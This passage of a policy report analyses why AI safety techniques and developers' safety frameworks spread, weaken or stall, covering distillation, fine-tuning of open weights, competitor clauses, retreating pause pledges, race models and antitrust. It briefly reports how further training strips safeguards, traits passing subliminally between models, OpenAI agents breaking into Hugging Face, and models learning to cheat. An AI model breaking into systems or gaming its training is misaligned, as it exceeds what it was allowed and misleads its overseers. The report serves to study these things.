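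A developer that distills reasoning skill from a competitor's model can damage safeguards its own model already had. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 and found them less safe than the safety-trained models they were built from. R1 was weaker on safety than OpenAI's o3-mini, so this doesn't show what would happen with a very safe teacher model.

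A student model can also pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. But the effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student started from the same base model. Rivals usually have different base models, so a developer that distils Claude into its own model probably can't rely on unrelated data to pass on Claude's safeguards.

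Distillation therefore tends to widen the gap between how far capabilities spread and how far safety techniques do. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled Claude, as Anthropic alleges, they could have gained some of its ability without adopting any of the methods Anthropic used to make it safe.

### Further training of open-weight models

Even a safeguard that a developer copies successfully may not last once the model's weights are public, because anyone can train the model further. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that further training can weaken safeguards by accident. When they trained Meta's Llama 2 chat model on a widely used set of ordinary, harmless instructions, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could train through the company's service,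 the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Training on just a few deliberately harmful examples weakened the safeguards far more.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist further training, with limited success. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined two such defences and found that small changes to the tests could make them fail. OpenAI assumed that further training could also remove the safeguards in gpt-oss. Before publishing the weights, its staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and used the results to decide whether to release it.

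The most durable safeguard so far is filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' general abilities, and the models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the conversation. Because the filtering comes before pretraining, a rival that wants to copy the method may have to wait until it trains its next base model.

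## Why did written safety policies spread, and why were they then weakened?

Safety frameworks are published with dates, so outsiders can tell when they spread much more precisely than they can for training safeguards. METR, the evaluation group, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026).

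The policy consisted mainly of if-then promises. If a model could help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. If Anthropic couldn't put the protections in place in time, it would pause.

| Developer | First published framework | Lag behind Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Late 2023 | About 3 months |
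| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 8 months |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | About 17 months |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | About 17 months |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | None by June 2026 | More than 32 months |

The date for OpenAI comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, and Google DeepMind lists its own date. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) dates the three frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) dates xAI's draft. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at the last four companies.

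METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with frameworks: Anthropic, the six others in the table with one, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen by including the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

After Anthropic published its safety framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own about as quickly as rivals later released reasoning models after OpenAI's first one. But DeepSeek, which released a reasoning model 130 days after OpenAI did, had still not published a framework more than two and a half years after Anthropic's.

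### What the frameworks have in common

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Danger thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
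| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that try to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

All twelve companies planned for changes to their policies, but only eight said when they would stop developing a model. These counts are generous because METR included statements of intention. Most of the policies cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and half cover the automation of AI research. Cohere and NVIDIA emphasize risks in particular uses, such as insecure code or discrimination, rather than only catastrophes.

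### Pressure, imitation and professional norms

Organisations in the same field tend to become alike, which sociologists call *institutional isomorphism*. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell set out the theory in 1983 and described three causes. Organisations yield to pressure from governments and others they depend on. When they are unsure what to do, they imitate rivals that seem successful. They also hire from the same professions, whose members carry shared ideas of good practice between jobs. A practice can spread in any of these ways without anyone showing that it works.

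Imitation and professional norms best explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic in adopting a written safety framework. No law required one in 2023, and nobody had experience managing dangers that models did not yet pose. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped to start a "race to the top" and that both companies adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. But Anthropic has an interest in taking the credit, all three companies could draw on METR's proposal, and OpenAI may have started writing its framework before it saw Anthropic's policy.

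Pressure better explains why the next group of companies published frameworks. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs the month of the Paris summit, and Meta said its framework was in line with the commitments it had signed. Google DeepMind had published a few days before the Seoul summit, so pressure may have influenced it too. But the pledge was voluntary, and at least eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework in December 2025.

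By 2026 the pressure to publish frameworks was partly legal, since California and the European Union had begun to require them from large developers. In May OpenAI (2026) published a second document explaining how its practices matched the new rules, and Anthropic has a similar one. Imitation still influenced the content. When Meta revised its policy in 2026 as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, it added loss of control over AI to its list of dangers, as several rivals already had. It also promised "preparedness reports" and a "model spec", terms close to OpenAI's own.

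### How much the frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a safety framework and change nothing else. One way to test for this is to check how much the company has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) scored the twelve companies' documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

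Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best-scoring company on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Companies can copy these practices without new science, because other industries have long used them. Yet only Anthropic gave a detailed description of a senior manager responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. This fits the prediction that techniques spread slowly when they give someone the power to stop a launch. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders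 could still override its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement.

The scores measure whether a company has written a promise down, not whether the promise is good or the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for a young field. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit whose staff helped develop the risk management model behind the criteria.

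There is some evidence that Anthropic's policy affected what it did. In 2024 the company checked its own compliance and admitted to lapses, such as finishing a round of evaluations three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. In May 2025 it introduced the stronger protections that its policy required for dangerous models, although it wasn't certain that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. But that same month, just as it first had to meet the policy's security standard, Anthropic announced that it had narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

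Companies write, apply and enforce these policies themselves. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton et al., 2026) compares this to Boeing's own employees doing much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed.

### Changes that companies did not announce

Companies revise their frameworks often, and readers who rely on the announcements can miss much of what has changed. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each change that mattered, Zhu asked whether a reader of the company's own account would learn of it. A change counted as partly announced if the company named the general subject but not what it had done. This gives two rates:

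strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, for example, it made 86 material changes. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The unannounced share is therefore 67% (58/86) by the strict measure, which includes partly announced changes, and 31% (27/86) by the lenient measure, which excludes them. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its commitments, but it didn't mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

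Anthropic was fairly typical. Across the eight revisions that came with an account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, a third of which came from Meta's 2026 revision. With those included, the share falls to just under half. Developers were adding commitments as well as weakening them, though the new ones don't necessarily make up for the old ones.

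Companies were less open about weakening their policies. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. In one case, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its danger levels. One threshold had covered AI that made research substantially faster than in 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". Google DeepMind removed the number and replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates".

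These announcements leave out weakenings more often than other changes. The writers may overlook some changes, but that would explain only why their accounts are incomplete, not this imbalance. Zhu thinks the pattern fits *decoupling*, in which an organisation keeps up a formal structure for outsiders while its real work goes on separately. Such an organisation would publicise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu doesn't claim that anyone meant to hide anything, since the writers may just have been more enthusiastic about the new parts.

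Claude models did the first round of coding and checked it. Zhu settled the disagreements, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, so the strict rate is less certain than the finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them.

### Clauses about competitors

Permission to weaken safeguards can also spread between rivals. Williams and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six companies' frameworks let them compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models. In the clearest cases, the framework allows a company to lower its protections if a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

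Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. In October 2024 it broadened the clause to cover any rival that had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Less than four months later, Google DeepMind wrote that its own adoption of safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It had taken about twice as long to follow Anthropic in publishing a framework. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, six months after Anthropic. The dates are consistent with copying, but the idea is simple enough that several companies could have had it separately. The spread was partly reversed in September 2025, when Google DeepMind removed its sentence and kept only a narrower allowance, mainly about security.

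OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for lowering the company's safety requirements in response to a rival. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the update divided safety experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

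The case for such clauses is that a safeguard prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. A company that keeps expensive protections might then lose customers without making the world much safer. These companies had in mind releases like Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which according to Anthropic had no meaningful safeguards against misuse.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could apply the clause reliably. The company would have to find out how dangerous a rival's model was and how well the rival protected it, and rivals keep much of this information private. Anthropic struggled to tell whether even its own model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a threshold. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, also increase with the number of people using poorly protected models, so a second careless company adds to the harm from the first.

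Small concessions can also accumulate. If five companies lowered their protections one after another, and each accepted a 10% increase in total risk, total risk would rise by 61%. Other industries seldom reason this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

### Promises to pause

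The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all retreated from their pledges to pause. Anthropic's change attracted the most attention. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if rivals did less. Since February 2026 it has started from a lower level, which it will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic had also committed to future security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, but it now presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry. It kept the protections it already had. It also promised to make a significant effort to match rivals' safeguards when they are more effective and it could adopt them at a similar cost, and to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

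In its first framework, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development" and take the measures listed in a table. In the 2026 version, Meta kept the reference to the table but removed the promise to stop from that sentence. Meta also tightened another rule in the same revision. It used to set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now asks whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one, so a dangerous model can now meet a threshold even if a competitor's model could do the same damage.

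The dates only partly support a claim by one of the institute's reviewers that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. OpenAI added its clause about competitors after Anthropic's broader clause of 2024, but ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse, but could not yet know whether any would.

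Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies did not clearly show that the risk was high. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade others to act, and ambiguous results were not persuasive.
- **Slow government action.** Anthropic had expected to coordinate with governments by the time models became more dangerous, but politicians had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.
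- **The cost of acting alone.** Anthropic had afforded the first set of stronger protections, but it thought a single company might find the next ones impossible. It cited a RAND report which judged that the highest level of security was not yet possible.

Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost. It argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. It also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive to deceive itself, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force it to pause.

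Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning, and prefer an honest change to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. But they point out that a company that blames a lack of regulation should campaign harder for it. The pledge was easy to make in 2023, when no model was close to the higher thresholds. It became harder to keep as models improved, so the original promise was weak evidence of what Anthropic would do under pressure.

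OpenAI justified its clause by saying that a rival's unprotected model would limit how much OpenAI's own protections could reduce the risk. The other companies with such clauses gave no detailed justification in their frameworks.

Some revisions have mainly strengthened the policies. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower thresholds that require action before a risk becomes severe, and stricter security against insiders. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's staff, calls the update an improvement and notes that, unlike earlier ones, it came without a press release.

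### What the AI Safety Index can show

For the 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave seven experts evidence on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The evidence came from public documents and a company survey, and covered the period up to 3 June. The experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them. The previous edition, in December 2025, used nearly the same method.

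| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 (F) |

The gap between the top three companies and the rest is large and appears in both editions, so it is probably real. Small changes between editions mean much less, because two experts left the panel, one joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Either the new panel or the new indicators could lower a company's score even if its conduct stayed the same. OpenAI's letter grade fell because of a difference of 0.03, and in one passage the institute still gives the grade as C+.

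A company's grade can also rise while its commitments weaken. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition in which the experts condemned the company for abandoning its pause commitment. The experts valued the detail of the framework's definitions, thresholds and outside reviews, and a company can improve all of these while promising less. Their written comments are therefore more useful than the grades for tracking whether a commitment is still in place.

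Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and that several experts on the panel share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. This objection is partly valid for product safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published framework.

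Anthropic also ranked first in Stelling and colleagues' study, but the two results are not independent, because the institute graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected.

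## What makes a company adopt, delay or refuse a rival's safety technique?

A company that is able to use a rival's safety technique still has to decide whether to bother. The Gillis' dispute with Horowitz turned partly on the difference between lacking the capacity to copy something and lacking a reason to. A simple inequality describes the second problem. A company adopts a technique if

B + P > C

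B is the private benefit, such as extra sales. P is the penalty the company expects to avoid, which is the fines, damages or lost contracts multiplied by their probability. C is the *safety cost*, or alignment tax, in money, speed or usefulness. The loss of usefulness can be the hardest to avoid. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that writes code well. Honest customers will pay for that skill, but it could also help attackers, so a developer that limits it makes the model less valuable to those customers.

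### Two techniques with the same cost

Suppose a company called Alder is considering two techniques. The first stops attackers from hijacking its customers' AI agents. The second is the three-week test for biological weapons risk, which delays each launch. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Hijacking defence | Weapons test |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefit (B) | 14 | 2 |
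| Penalty avoided (P) | 1 | 3 |
| Safety cost (C) | 10 | 10 |
| Result for Alder | +5 | −5 |
| Harm to outsiders prevented | 1 | 100 |

Alder adopts the hijacking defence and refuses the weapons test. The test would do far more good, but mostly for people who will never pay Alder anything. A law could reverse the refusal by fining companies that skip the test. If the fine were $20 million and Alder saw a 40% chance that regulators would catch it, P would rise by $8 million, bringing the total of B and P to $13 million, which is more than the cost.

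### How a rival's choice changes the sum

The $10 million cost of the weapons test has two parts. Specialists cost $4 million, and the delay sends $6 million in sales to Alder's competitor, Birch. If Birch runs the same test and accepts the same delay, neither company takes sales from the other. With identical figures for Birch, the results are:

| | Birch tests | Birch doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
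| **Alder tests** | Alder +1, Birch +1 | Alder −5, Birch +6 |
| **Alder doesn't test** | Alder +6, Birch −5 | Both 0 |

Alder earns more by skipping the test whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. So both skip it and earn nothing, though each would have earned $1 million if both had run it. The lawyer Nicholas Felstead describes this kind of race to the bottom in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). He quotes earlier work by Amanda Askell and colleagues, who called it a collective action problem.

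A rival's adoption can also make refusal more expensive. Suppose that once Birch starts testing, customers and courts come to regard testing as normal, and Alder would lose $7 million by refusing. Refusing would now leave Alder $1 million worse off, while testing would leave it $1 million better off. Alder would follow Birch, but it still wouldn't go first. Some companies have written a similar calculation into their safety frameworks, which let them lower protections when a rival does.

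*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race more generally. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and safety slows it down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. *Enmity*, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

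If two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by d, the leader can afford a safety level of

s = d / e (up to a maximum of 1)

If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. The second team could then overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the second team doesn't try to overtake.

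The model implies that a company with a small lead has the most to lose from a safeguard that slows it down. The leading AI developers fit that description, since they have typically held first place for only about seven weeks. The model also implies that information about capabilities can increase the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety that it would not have if it were unsure. But the model assumes that a single winner takes everything and that more safety always means less speed, and neither assumption holds in every real case.

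### Customers and incidents

Customers raise B when a technique solves a problem they can see. Researchers, officials and AI developers who met in Singapore in May 2026 concluded that worries about reliability and security were among the main obstacles to the use of AI agents. A defence against hijacking can therefore win business. Delaney and colleagues also expected a good safety record to attract customers and staff, and they cited surveys in which most people worried about AI risks. But survey answers are weaker evidence of demand than purchases, and few customers can tell whether a developer tested for weapons risk.

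Governments are unusual customers because they may care about harm to the public. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to keep their federal contracts. But a government can also punish a company for the limits it sets. After Anthropic fell out with the US Defense Department, the government designated the company a supply chain risk, which kept federal contractors from using its products.

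Companies sometimes adopt safeguards that neither customers nor the law requires, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025 when they strengthened their protections against biological weapons misuse. Fear of a scandal may explain part of this, and the values of leaders and staff may explain some of the rest. But Delaney and colleagues warned that companies could become more driven by profit as more money was at stake.

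A serious incident can quickly change a company's decision about a safety technique. OpenAI introduced its blocking evaluations after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in also affected the debate in Congress. According to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems to the bill.

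An accident at one company can also give its competitors a reason to cooperate. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government suspended deepwater drilling even for companies that had nothing to do with the spill. The American Petroleum Institute then set up the Center for Offshore Safety, whose members develop safety programmes that outside auditors assess.

### Outside testers, staff and publications

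Outside testers can make a company more likely to adopt a safety technique because they make a weakness harder to ignore. For example, OpenAI had widened its internal monitoring by October 2026, after outside testers found gaps in it. However, companies control how much access testers get, and a company that expects bad results can give them less.

People who change employers mostly make a technique easier to adopt, because they bring tacit knowledge that the new employer would otherwise have to develop. Hoagy Cunningham and Dan Mossing may both have brought such knowledge to Anthropic, but the company was already investing heavily in interpretability, so their moves are weak evidence that a researcher could persuade a less interested developer to adopt a technique.

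Publishing a technique also makes it easier for rivals to copy. The 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues collected show what companies were willing to study and share up to July 2024. Fifty of them concerned human feedback or interpretability. The team assessed how each research area could help a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback could help with all three. Interpretability could help companies comply with rules that require them to explain an AI system's decisions.

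Delaney and colleagues saw little commercial incentive in three areas: deliberate small-scale demonstrations of misbehaviour, the safety of groups of AI systems, and new designs meant to be safe from the start. Only three of the 80 papers fell into these areas, and they expected progress there to be slow without outside funding. That now looks too pessimistic for at least the first area, since Anthropic published a large study in 2025 of models that learned to cheat. The general pattern still fits the inequality, because the companies published most where safety research could also improve a product.

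### Legal duties

A law that covers every competitor can remove one of the largest costs, the sales a company loses to competitors during a delay. If Alder and Birch both have to run the weapons test, the cost of compliance falls from $10 million to $4 million.

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. In the example, a $1 million fine would not persuade Alder to run a test that leaves it $5 million worse off. Companies also decide most of what their frameworks promise, so they can lower their risk of a violation by promising less. The law therefore encourages companies to publish frameworks and follow them, but gives them little reason to copy a particular safeguard.

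The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act still applies to companies that refuse the code, and it set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin to fine developers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is enough to change its decision about almost any technique in this report.

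Congress could still weaken the California law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By mid-September, committees had passed 11 federal AI bills, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

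Anthropic has proposed its own bill, which would also override some state laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a confidential draft that Politico obtained. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, test developers' models periodically, and report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

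A company that already pays for outside testing benefits when the law makes its rivals pay too, so Anthropic's support for such rules is consistent with both self-interest and concern for the public. An evaluator that needs repeat business might also hesitate to deliver bad news, even if no single payment depends on the result.

### How antitrust law may deter cooperation

Alder and Birch could also solve their problem by agreeing that both will test, but US antitrust law may discourage them from trying. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, as illegal *per se*, so a good motive is no defence. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

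Felstead applies these rules to several kinds of cooperation between AI developers.

| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Testing each other's models, sharing incident reports or jointly building models for safety tests | Probably low |
| Exchanging technical information | Higher if it reveals prices, release dates or product plans |
| Agreeing to pause development | High, because it limits output |
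| Setting a minimum price for safer models to fund safety work | Very high, because it fixes prices |
| Giving one company business customers and the other consumers | Very high, because it divides the market |

The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. Felstead considers a scheme in which a dangerous test result at one developer leads the others to pause similar work. If each company decides alone, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract to pause together is much riskier. If each developer signs up separately with the same outside auditor, one company's failed test still stops its rivals' work, but the auditor's independence would give the companies a better defence than they would have under a joint contract. A pause that the law requires does not violate antitrust law.

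A promise in OpenAI's charter could raise the same problem. OpenAI said that if a careful rival came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it could hardly assist a rival without some kind of agreement.

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge. But he worries that companies avoid it because they can't be sure, and because a long investigation is costly even for a company that wins. His main evidence is that Anthropic has asked regulators for clearer guidance. He does not describe any project that a developer abandoned for fear of antitrust law.

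Antitrust law is a poor explanation for why companies don't use published safety techniques. A developer can read about Anthropic's work on inoculation prompting and try the technique without making any agreement with Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic even tested each other's models in 2025 under the existing rules. The law is more likely to prevent companies from pausing development together, or from exchanging unpublished details that would make a technique easier to copy.

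### Proposals to reduce the legal risk

Felstead proposes two changes to legislation and two that regulators could make themselves:

- Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This law already guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and lets companies that notify the government avoid triple damages. It doesn't protect limits on output, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review.
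- Congress could copy the antitrust exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a version for risks from advanced AI models.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines protected some groups with a combined market share of 20% or less, which would be of little use to the largest AI developers, so Felstead wants a separate safe harbour for AI safety.
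- Developers could ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The department can decline to answer, and it can change its mind later.

Guidance from regulators would not stop private lawsuits. In September 2026 four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for cooperation on a slowdown, and leaders of the other companies had publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

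Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that companies would need a "narrow waiver" from the government for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that they needn't wait for an exemption. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the antitrust complaint uses both statements as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. The complaint doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake. Other companies may conclude that asking publicly for permission is risky. But OpenAI's willingness to proceed suggests that legal uncertainty doesn't always deter cooperation.

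Experts and officials disagree about an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to protect legitimate work on security risks. Gold (2026) reported that senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. The Trump administration accused the companies of "moat-digging", or protecting themselves from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests.

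The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities should get special treatment. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from regulators. One said industries have long used safety as an excuse for rules that reduce competition.

Another expert questioned whether the rule of reason can handle such agreements, because it weighs benefits *to competition*, and fewer catastrophes may not count as one. The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in 1978, when the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap engineering endangered the public. A joint safety test might still pass because it doesn't restrict competition much. A pause would have more difficulty because its purpose is to slow companies down.

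### Known methods that companies don't use

Companies could share many safety practices at little risk to themselves or the public. They can usually publish how they assess risks, stage attacks on their own models, work with outside auditors, report incidents, check new employees' backgrounds, or divide duties so that no one can release a model alone. Publishing these practices reveals little about how to build a better model.

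For riskier subjects, such as evaluations and training safeguards, AI developers could follow the cybersecurity industry, which publishes general advice but shares the instructions for implementing it only within smaller groups. A rival outside those groups would then lack the details it most needs to copy a technique well.

Companies often fail to use safety methods they already know, so better sharing would solve only part of the problem. Participants in the Singapore meeting agreed that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They concluded that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives and ways to hold developers accountable. The group had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry.

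Their clearest example is sexual abuse imagery. Developers can filter it out of training data, and there are tools to detect or label images that models produce. The group considered this science fairly mature. The main obstacles were a lack of common standards, failure to adopt the methods, and safeguards that users can remove. In the inequality, more research might lower C, but raising P would probably achieve more for these methods.

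### Could better safety techniques increase the danger?

Some people concerned about AI risk argue that new safety techniques could make a catastrophe more likely if only careful companies use them. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable models improve them faster, because they attract more investment and can use their models for research.
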